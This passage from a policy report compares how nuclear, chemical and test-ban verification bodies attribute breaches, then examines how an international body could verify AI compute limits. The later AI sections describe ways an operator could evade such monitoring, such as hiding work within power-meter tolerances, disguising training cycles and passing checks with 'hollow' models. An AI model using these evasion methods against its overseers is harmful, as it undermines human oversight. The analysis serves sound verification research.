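The American accusations against Russia are even harder to assess. In 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" carrying out very small nuclear tests. Rodgers and Bermudez write that the State Department's annual compliance reports have consistently found Russia in breach of its testing moratorium. These accusations rest on American intelligence and, unlike the Lop Nor charge, have come without a published seismic reading that outsiders could examine.

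The monitoring network can contribute almost nothing here. Some of the suspected experiments are hydronuclear, meaning that a chain reaction sustains itself only briefly and may release very little energy. In a briefing, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026) treats any such release as a violation because the treaty sets a limit of zero. Liang writes that all the negotiating parties shared this understanding. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and add that the line between permitted and forbidden experiments is technically hard to draw.

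American intelligence may well be right about Russia, but PISM notes that in 1997 the CIA initially mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. Seismologists elsewhere could study that earthquake for themselves, but they could not do the same for an experiment too small to shake the ground.

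## How do the nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons bodies divide the same work?

The CTBTO did not know what had caused the tremors near Lop Nor. Even if it had known, governments would have made the final judgement. Two other organisations expect more of their staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its inspectors must report any state that breaks its agreement. A team at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In both organisations, member governments still decide whether a state has committed a breach.

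### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's 1956 Statute sets out the nuclear safeguards procedure. It makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance" with a state's undertakings. They must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must send the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it must call on the state to remedy it. The Board must also report the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

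The article refers to the "recipient State", apparently because the drafters were thinking of countries that received reactors or fuel through the agency. The Board's own penalties fit that situation, since it can cut off assistance and ask for materials back. The agency's General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, by a two-thirds majority and on the Board's recommendation. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind other countries.

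The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* says this procedure is "clear, straightforward, and automatic" in theory. In practice, the staff can describe a state's failures without calling them non-compliance, and the Board can wait before acting. VCDNP (2022) counted only six formal cases in the agency's history.

### What the staff concluded about Iran

Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, so it must declare its nuclear material and let the agency check the declaration. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors visited three places that Iran had not declared and found man-made uranium particles at each. In a statement to the Board published by Iran Watch, IAEA (2025), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had repeatedly given either no explanation or one that was not technically credible, and that it had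 "sought to sanitize the locations".

The Board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate. In November 2024 it also asked for a full assessment, which the secretariat delivered on 31 May 2025. The secretariat concluded that three sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It could not tell whether that material was still outside its supervision. But it found "no credible indications" that such a programme was continuing, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stressed at the time.

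The secretariat carried out the first three of the six steps from measurement to response. Inspectors measured the particles, laboratories showed that they were man-made, and analysts identified the activity that produced them. Attribution was hardly an issue, because a state must account for nuclear material on its own territory.

The staff also did part of the fifth step, which is finding a breach. Iran had stopped applying a rule that requires early design information about new nuclear facilities, and Grossi told the Board that this was "contrary to its legal obligations". The International Data Centre's staff would never offer such a legal conclusion. Even so, the report did not declare Iran in non-compliance, according to *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence research institute. The secretariat set out the facts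 and some of the legal argument, and left the formal finding to the Board.

### Nineteen votes out of thirty-five

The Board made that finding on 12 June 2025. Its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), bases the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities. The Board did not find that Iran had diverted material to a weapon or was building one.

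A secretariat can document non-cooperation more easily than most breaches, because its staff know whether a government has answered their questions. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, that inability can itself be a reason to go to the Security Council, so a state cannot use uncertainty it caused by withholding information as a defence.

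The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The Board postponed its report to the Security Council. The Statute requires such a report but sets no deadline, and the Board voted to send it almost fifteen months later.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | What the Board did |
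|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | Found Iran in non-compliance |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 | Restated the finding after a year without verification |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

The IAEA's Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, so abstentions don't count against a resolution. The test ban's Executive Council would need two-thirds of its full membership for most matters of substance. Under that rule, a board of 35 would need 24 votes, and none of these three resolutions would have passed. Whether the Board finds a breach therefore depends on its voting rule as well as on the inspectors' evidence.

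### Was the report a pretext for war?

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined on 21 June. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, called the agency's report "absolutely biased". In remarks quoted by Dawn, he argued that Western governments had used the report to write the resolution, which then gave Israel a "final pretext" for war.

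Grossi told CNN after the attacks began that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, Rudaw reported. Baghaei replied that this came too late and that the agency's report had obscured the truth. But the report had already stated two weeks before the attacks that there were no credible signs of a continuing secret programme. Iran's formal rebuttal, its Permanent Mission's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, relied on the lack of any evidence of diversion to military purposes.

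In the same interview, according to Okaz, Grossi said that a decision to use force was political and had nothing to do with the agency's reports. Israel gave a different reason. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a weapon "in a very short time", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*, and RUSI notes that Israel cited its own intelligence. A campaign on that scale also takes more than a day to prepare.

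So the resolution probably did not cause the attack. It may still have made the attack easier to defend in public, and one of the governments that wrote the resolution joined the bombing nine days later. No public evidence shows how much this mattered.

RUSI concedes that Iran's complaint about a politicised Board "may technically hold some water", since Western governments proposed the finding and an earlier Board resolution had asked for the report. But it finds the accusation against the agency's staff unconvincing, because the agency had raised the same concerns under several directors general.

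RUSI also warns that other governments may now fear that openness to inspectors will help an enemy choose targets. This danger comes from collecting and reporting information, so an agency that never accused anyone would face it too.

### The inspectors shut out

In early July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending all cooperation with the agency. The two sides later agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. In November the Board passed another resolution, urging Iran to apply safeguards fully and account for its enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling that agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

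The Board tried again in June 2026, demanding full access and regretting that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance over the previous year, in a resolution titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026). In September, while Iran was again at war with the United States and Israel, the Board reported the country to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

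Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, but it promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Western governments reject this explanation, saying that Grossi saw "no current technical reason" for keeping inspectors out of the bombed facilities (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

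In the quarter before that November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Since June 2025, they have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is technically close to weapons grade. The agency can therefore no longer carry out even the first step, measuring, for the material that worries governments most.

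### Who used the gas?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's secretariat carries out inspections and tries to resolve any doubts with the state concerned. If it cannot, it must inform the Executive Council, a group of member states that considers cases of non-compliance. This procedure works better for gaps in a declaration or a suspicious factory than for repeated gas attacks in a civil war, where the government and its opponents blame each other.

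In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission for Syria. It established whether someone had used chemicals as weapons, but not who had done so. For example, it found that chemical attacks had taken place at Ltamenah on three days in March 2017 and at Saraqib in February 2018, but did not name the perpetrators. Its work ended at the third step, identifying the event.

In 2015, the Security Council gave the fourth step, attribution, to a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the UN. According to OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the mechanism concluded that there was "sufficient information to determine" that Syrian government forces had carried out three chemical attacks in 2014 and 2015, and that Syria was responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for attacks at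 Marea and Um-Housh.

The phrase "sufficient information to determine" describes the evidence without claiming certainty. The mechanism also named a state or an armed group as responsible, rather than convicting a person of a crime.

The Khan Shaykhun finding came on 26 October 2017. The mechanism's mandate lapsed the following month because Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal. Syria still faced accusations of chemical attacks, but no international body had the job of identifying who was responsible.

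### Eighty-two votes to twenty-four

Eleven countries, including Britain, France and the United States, asked for a special session of all OPCW members, where no state has a veto. The session met in June 2018, three months after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. Britain proposed that the secretariat itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria.

OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and none got more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their rival to the British draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi later withdrew. The British draft passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The states voting against it included Russia, Syria, China and Iran, but also India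 and South Africa.

The decision covers attacks where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and the joint mechanism did not issue a report. The secretariat must identify the perpetrators by reporting all information that may be relevant to the weapons' origin. It sends its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration". The staff therefore identify who carried out the attack, and governments then consider the breach.

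In cases like these, though, very little separates the two steps. The Convention bans any use of chemical weapons, so once investigators show that a member state's forces used sarin, there is hardly a legal question left. The 2018 decision went straight from the joint mechanism's findings to the legal conclusion that Syria's use of chemical weapons established "by direct implication" that it had failed to declare and destroy its whole stockpile. The Iran case was different because the Board had to judge whether years of partial answers amounted to non-compliance.

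Outside Syria, the secretariat needs an invitation to help identify those responsible for an attack. A state investigating a possible attack on its own territory can ask the Director-General for experts. After the Salisbury attack, the OPCW confirmed the use of a nerve agent and the British government accused Russia.

Russia and Syria objected that the Convention gives the secretariat no power to assign blame, and that this power belongs to the Security Council. The text gives them some support, because the decision relies on general provisions, such as the Conference's duty to oversee the Convention and the secretariat's duty to carry out verification. None of the provisions it cites mentions identifying perpetrators. But the Conference may take decisions on any matter within the Convention's scope, which plainly includes the use of chemical weapons. The Russian position would also have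 left attribution to the Security Council, where Russia could block it and had just done so.

Opponents tried again at the regular conference that November. States "overwhelmingly rejected" attempts by Russia, Iran, China and Syria to reverse the decision, according to a British ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2018). The conference then passed the organisation's budget by 99 votes to 27.

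The new team published its first findings in April 2020. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah, in the three attacks for which the Fact-Finding Mission had not named a perpetrator. This standard also falls short of certainty. Syria had refused to cooperate with the team or let it visit the sites, and it rejected the findings. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights.

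### Syria after Assad

Bashar al-Assad's government, which the investigators had named, fell in December 2024. On 26 May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that its staff and Syria's interim authorities had found chemical weapons that Assad's government had never declared, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). The discovery supports the 2018 decision's inference about hidden weapons, but it does not by itself show who carried out any particular attack.

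In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). By September inspections had resumed, and the OPCW had confirmed that the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such effort since 2014 according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November Syria's state news agency reported that the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, had praised the new government's cooperation (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

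Syria let the investigators back in after a change of government that their findings had not caused. The team's earlier accusations did not stop the new government from working with the OPCW. It had good reason to accept them, because they were against the enemy it had defeated.

### When the parties inspect each other

Some arms control treaties have no international staff. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The two governments also exchanged data and watched each other by satellite. They could discuss complaints in a joint commission, but it had no independent members and could not rule against either government. The treaty expired in February 2026.

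| Step | IAEA | OPCW in Syria since 2018 | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Inspectors and laboratories | Fact-Finding Mission | Each party |
| Characterising | Inspectors and laboratories | Fact-Finding Mission | Each party |
| Identifying | Secretariat | Fact-Finding Mission | Each party |
| Attributing | Rarely in doubt | Attribution team | Rarely in doubt |
| Finding a breach | Board, after staff report on compliance | Executive Council and Conference | Each party |
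| Deciding on a response | Board, General Conference or Security Council | Conference or Security Council | Each party |

Party-to-party verification worked for two countries with large intelligence services and many weapons experts, because each could check the other's declarations without trusting anyone else. A treaty with many members cannot easily copy this, because most of them could not afford to inspect the others and would have to rely on what one of the great powers told them.

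### Does naming a violator cost a secretariat its access?

Iran seems to show that it does, but the bombing began a day after the June 2025 finding, so we can't separate the effects of the two. Iran had also already been restricting inspectors for several years.

The resolution of November 2025 is better evidence, because Iran cancelled the inspection agreement in direct response to it. But the Board passed the resolution, and the staff lost their promised access even though they had made no new accusation. Iranian officials likewise blamed Grossi personally for a finding that governments had made. Leaving the judgement to states did not protect the inspectors from a government that refused to distinguish between them and the Board.

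Staff who avoid blaming anyone can also lose trust. Grossi has declined to accuse Russia directly of breaking nuclear safety principles at Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian power plant under Russian occupation. RUSI reports that this has greatly exasperated Ukraine, but defends a strictly technical approach as essential to keeping access in such places. A secretariat may need both the occupier's permission to enter a plant and the victim's confidence that its reports are honest.

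In Syria, the clearest harm was to the joint mechanism, which lost its mandate within weeks of its most serious finding. Russia could close it because its mandate depended on the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The team that replaced it answers to an organisation in which Russia has one vote among many. This protected the team from being closed, but did not get it into Syria while Assad ruled.

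Some of the access that a secretariat seems to lose by naming a violator might disappear anyway. Under New START, which had no secretariat, inspections stopped during the pandemic. In August 2022, as relations collapsed over the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. The United States did not formally declare Russia in non-compliance until January 2023.

### Does it produce action?

The IAEA Board has now reported Iran to the Security Council twice. After the first report, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it refused. After the second, in 2026, action is unlikely because Russia and China oppose the report and can veto any response, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). They joined Iran in a statement that the report "lacks a legal basis". The staff's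 evidence about undeclared nuclear work was no weaker in 2026 than in 2006, and the main change was in Russia's and China's positions.

A secretariat may have no more influence when it clears a state than when it reports evidence of a breach. In March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded that month. RUSI points out that the agency had lost credibility in Washington by missing much of Iraq's earlier programme, which made its reassurance easier to dismiss.

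Naming the perpetrator in Syria led the Conference to take away the Assad government's vote in the organisation, though this did not make the government hand over its hidden weapons. The findings also gave other governments a common account of who had used sarin, one that did not rest only on American or British intelligence. The findings could be more valuable in later trials, because the 2018 decision required the secretariat to preserve its information and pass it to the UN's investigative body for Syria.

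This evidence comes from very few cases. The IAEA has had only a handful of formal non-compliance cases, and the OPCW's attribution team has a standing mandate for only one country. These also tend to be cases where quieter methods had already failed and the government had powerful allies, often during a war. They may therefore make naming a violator look more harmful and less effective than it would be in an ordinary dispute. None can be compared with the case of a similar state that a secretariat could have named but chose not to.

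## What evidence could an AI verification body report?

An AI verification body would have to rely mostly on chip counts, measurements taken while the chips were working, and the operator's records. In Iran, inspectors found uranium particles well over a decade after the work that left them there, but a training run leaves no such residue. When it ends, the same chips are in the same racks, and the product is a file that its owner can copy or hide.

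*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how AI verification could work. Operators of large data centres would declare what they own and what they use it for. Inspectors would then check that the operator did the declared work, that this work obeyed the rules, that it accounts for everything the known data centres did, and that nobody is running a hidden data centre. A cheat has to get past only one of these four checks, so the weakest one largely determines how good the whole system is.

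The study describes six largely independent "layers" of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using the human sources with little preparation, but a small and loyal team might evade them. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

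| Evidence | Who would hold the sensor or record | State of the method in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Chip makers and owners, inspectors, and any state with satellites | Usable now for large sites |
| Data centre inspections | Inspectors from an international body or the other party | Usable almost immediately |
| Electricity use | Inspectors, with a meter on the site's power supply | Meters exist, but converting readings into operations is unreliable |
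| Records of chip activity | The operator's own chips, or jointly vetted devices on the cables | Some chip features exist, and the external devices are at the design stage |
| Re-running declared work | A small computing cluster that both sides trust | Feasible in principle, but not proven against a determined cheat |

### Finding and counting the chips

Chips are easier to track than most things an AI treaty might restrict, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Inspectors could record new chips as they left the factory.

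Chips already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI had located sites housing only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Some chips are also traded illicitly. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

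Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below that. Even a site with 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner tried hard enough to hide it.

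Inspectors could count the chips at a known site, look for tampering and install cameras. The March 2026 *Summary* of verification methods from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, says this could begin almost immediately with existing technology. Chips might also prove their location remotely by exchanging signals with several servers, because the delays would show roughly how far away each chip was. But a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret digital key and use it to make another device answer in its place from somewhere else.

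A count of a site's chips shows only what the site could have done. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to discover an unauthorised training run.

### How much a power meter can show

Wasil and colleagues also expected that a fairly accurate reading of a data centre's energy use would yield a reasonable estimate of the operations performed. Later measurements make this look optimistic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

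P = rF + P₀

P is the power drawn, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ covers everything else, such as cooling and idle chips. The meter measures only P, while the operator controls the other three. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy used by the same kind of 16-bit arithmetic varied twofold, mostly because some numbers take less energy to multiply than others. An operator could therefore run its declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work, and the total power would still be consistent with its declaration.

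Kimpson and colleagues measure hidden work against what the chip could do if it ran its declared type of arithmetic at full speed for the whole period. They hid 0.41 of that amount in an actual test. Their theoretical ceiling is 1.16, which assumes that everything favours the cheat at once. (It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic.)

To lower the ceiling to 0.059, inspectors must read the meter, re-run the declared work, know how fast the chips' clocks were running, and be able to assume that any hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads that the researchers measured. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. The figures also come from one model of chip, and Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a version for a whole data centre.

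### Was it training?

A power meter may be better at showing what kind of work the chips were doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, often about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Answering customers' queries doesn't produce this pattern.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. Their classifier distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

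A treaty body would more likely get one power meter for a whole building. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) have since published such rates for simulated data centres in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without training.

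They then tried eight ways of disguising the training. The most effective, drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale training, the operator also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get an equally good model with this disguise.

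These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data, and other kinds of work with a regular cycle also set off the detector. The daily test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If real sites behaved like the simulated ones, a body watching 500 of them would get about 180 false alarms a year, far fewer than the roughly 5,000 events a year that the test ban's screening examines and cannot dismiss. But each alarm would point to a particular company's data centre, and someone would have to investigate it.

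### Does the declared run match the work?

Chips could record their own activity. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could log the chip's work and digitally sign the log. Leading chip designers already offer versions of this. But the inspected state would hold the chips, perhaps for years, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a serious attack.

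Separate devices could record the data passing between chips instead, so that inspectors would not have to trust the operator's hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which a monitoring processor for every chip would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. The count would then follow the model from chip to chip. The processors would have to avoid double-counting. If two chips build on the same result, which took 10²⁰ operations, adding their receipts would count those operations twice.

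Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work. The operator would save copies of the model at many points during training. Inspectors would choose some stretches at random, run them again on trusted computers, and see whether they arrived at the same next copy. They would not need to repeat much. If a fraction f of the stretches is false and inspectors re-run n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

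1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the stretches were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false stretch. But AI computations do not always repeat exactly, and an operator could design its code or data so that a false stretch passes the check.

Re-running work can confirm that a declared run happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors would compare the total verified work with what the site could have done, looking for a gap large enough for a forbidden run.

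Specialists disagree about how soon states could rely on any of this. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think inspectors could verify rules on data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that estimates for mechanisms built into hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Rival states have not yet tried such a system on each other, so there is little evidence to settle the matter.

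### Ten thousand chips for thirty days

Suppose a treaty limits any training run to 10²⁵ operations. The figure is invented, but Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed bans starting at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Inspectors count 10,000 chips at a site, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly the power of an H100. The chips run for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. At full speed they would perform:

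10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.59 × 10²⁵ operations

Real chips do less than this because they spend time waiting for data and each other. The share of their capacity that they use is called their utilisation.

| Utilisation | Operations in 30 days | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | About half |
| 38.6% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Equal |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 4% over |
| 60% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 56% over |

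Even if the inspectors knew the number of chips and the running time exactly, they might not be able to tell whether the site had stayed within the limit. If they could only place utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent, the data would be consistent with both compliance and breach. An accuser and the operator would each cite the end of the range that supported their case.

A power meter might not help. Suppose the operator declares a utilisation of 21.6 per cent, or about 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If as much work could be hidden on each of the 10,000 chips as on the one that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the site could perform another 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations unnoticed, which is more than the limit. The hidden operations in the test used 8-bit arithmetic, which the researchers do not consider a practical way to train a frontier model. But assuming 16-bit arithmetic instead only lowers their theoretical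 ceiling from 1.16 to 0.66, which would still leave room for a forbidden run.

With the full set of extra checks and assumptions, inspectors could use the same meter to show that the site stayed within the limit. The ceiling of 0.059 allows at most 1.5 × 10²⁴ hidden operations. Adding the declared work brings the total to about 7.1 × 10²⁴, comfortably below the limit. The meter's usefulness therefore depends heavily on what else the operator lets inspectors do.

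### What an exact count would leave open

Even if inspectors established that the chips performed exactly 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, they would still need to know which operations count. Chips often repeat calculations during training because this takes less memory than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the inspected chips repeated calculations at the same rate, the training itself needed only 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Whether the operator broke the limit would depend on how the treaty defined an operation.

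The chips may also have been doing something other than training. If they spent the month answering customers' queries, a limit on training would not apply, however many operations they performed. Some work is hard to classify as training or ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well, so part of the training looks much like ordinary use.

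It can also be unclear where one run ends and another begins. An operator could train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations in March, start from the saved copy in April, and add another 6 × 10²⁴. That could be two permitted runs or one forbidden run. Good records would show that the April work built on the March model, but the treaty would have to specify whether to add the two amounts together. One proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison limits a full run to 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model to 10²³.

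Even a clear breach of the compute limit would not show that the model was dangerous. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and says that AI capabilities are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Baker and colleagues treat choosing a technical rule that reduces the danger as a separate, unsolved problem. This is less of a problem for the test ban because it prohibits the explosion itself, while a compute limit restricts a quantity that governments can measure more easily than the danger.

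### Why a fixed limit loses its meaning

The link between computing and capability also weakens over time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

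This estimate concerns the cost of using a model, while a treaty would limit the computing used to train one, so negotiators could not simply divide their limit by 13 each year. But the two are related. The cost fell about six times as fast as the price of computing power, so cheaper chips explain only part of the drop. Much of the rest probably comes from models and software that need fewer operations for the same result. Koopmanschap and Barten expect improved methods to reduce the computing needed to create dangerous capabilities too.

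Suppose training methods became three times as efficient each year, again an invented figure. Two years after the treaty was signed, a run just below the limit of 10²⁵ operations could produce a model that would have needed nearly 9 × 10²⁵ at signing. Every operator could obey the treaty while building models it was meant to prevent.

States could lower the limit regularly, but they would have to agree how fast. Estimates of progress vary with the test: *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual cost reductions of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. A lower limit would also be harder to police. A site with 1,000 chips running at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month while drawing only about one megawatt, and satellite images would probably not reveal it.

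The relevant computing could eventually move out of data centres. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The cards run these models but did not train them, and a limit on large training runs would not stop people from running a capable model that has already been released. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the newest systems while governments prepare defences.

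### Evidence too sensitive to share

The test ban's data centre can send every state its raw recordings because seismic data contain few secrets. An AI verification body could share chip counts and energy totals in much the same way, but these are the least conclusive evidence it could report, and some governments would worry about giving an enemy a list of targets.

The records that could settle a dispute include training data, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. If the body gave every member the raw evidence, it could spread the technology the treaty was supposed to control and reveal the operator's commercial secrets.

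Inspectors may also need to keep their tests secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. An operator who saw the questions in advance could also train the model to pass.

Several proposals would therefore release only a checked result. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes one procedure:

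1. Devices on the cables record the data passing between chips and compute a hash of it. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, but that does not reveal what the data contain.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed computer system, which checks them against the hashes and runs tests that both sides have agreed.
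5. The system releases the result in a format fixed in advance, and nothing else.

The operator cannot invent a more innocent history afterwards, because the hashes would no longer match. The inspectors never see the data.

Both sides would need to trust the sealed system. Some recent AI chips offer **confidential computing**, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their private data and see only the output. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which each side kept its data private. Harack considers this good enough for commercial models, but neither Harack nor the UN Scientific Advisory Board would rely on it to keep out a powerful state.

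For the most sensitive work, the two sides could jointly build and guard a **neutral data centre**. They could also use a **zero-knowledge proof**, which shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. The working draft treats such proofs as a fallback until they mature. Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that a "hollow" model can, with little computation, pass some proofs about how a model is used.

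A government that distrusts the International Data Centre's bulletin can reanalyse the original recordings, but with a sealed system it might learn only whether a site had passed or failed. It could inspect the program line by line beforehand but could not repeat the analysis on the operator's data. The states that agreed on the test would already have decided much of what counts as compliance, and everyone else would have to trust that the system had applied it correctly.

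A failed check would not show why it failed either. The working draft notes that a hash might fail to match because the operator cheated, because a cosmic ray altered one digit in a computer's memory, or because the checking software made a mistake. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, but cheats would have little to fear if inspectors accepted every excuse. The draft calls for both sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps that ends in a clear explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks. Each step could require the operator to reveal more, so an innocent company with valuable secrets might resist as hard as a guilty one.

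## Who would declare a breach under existing AI treaty proposals?

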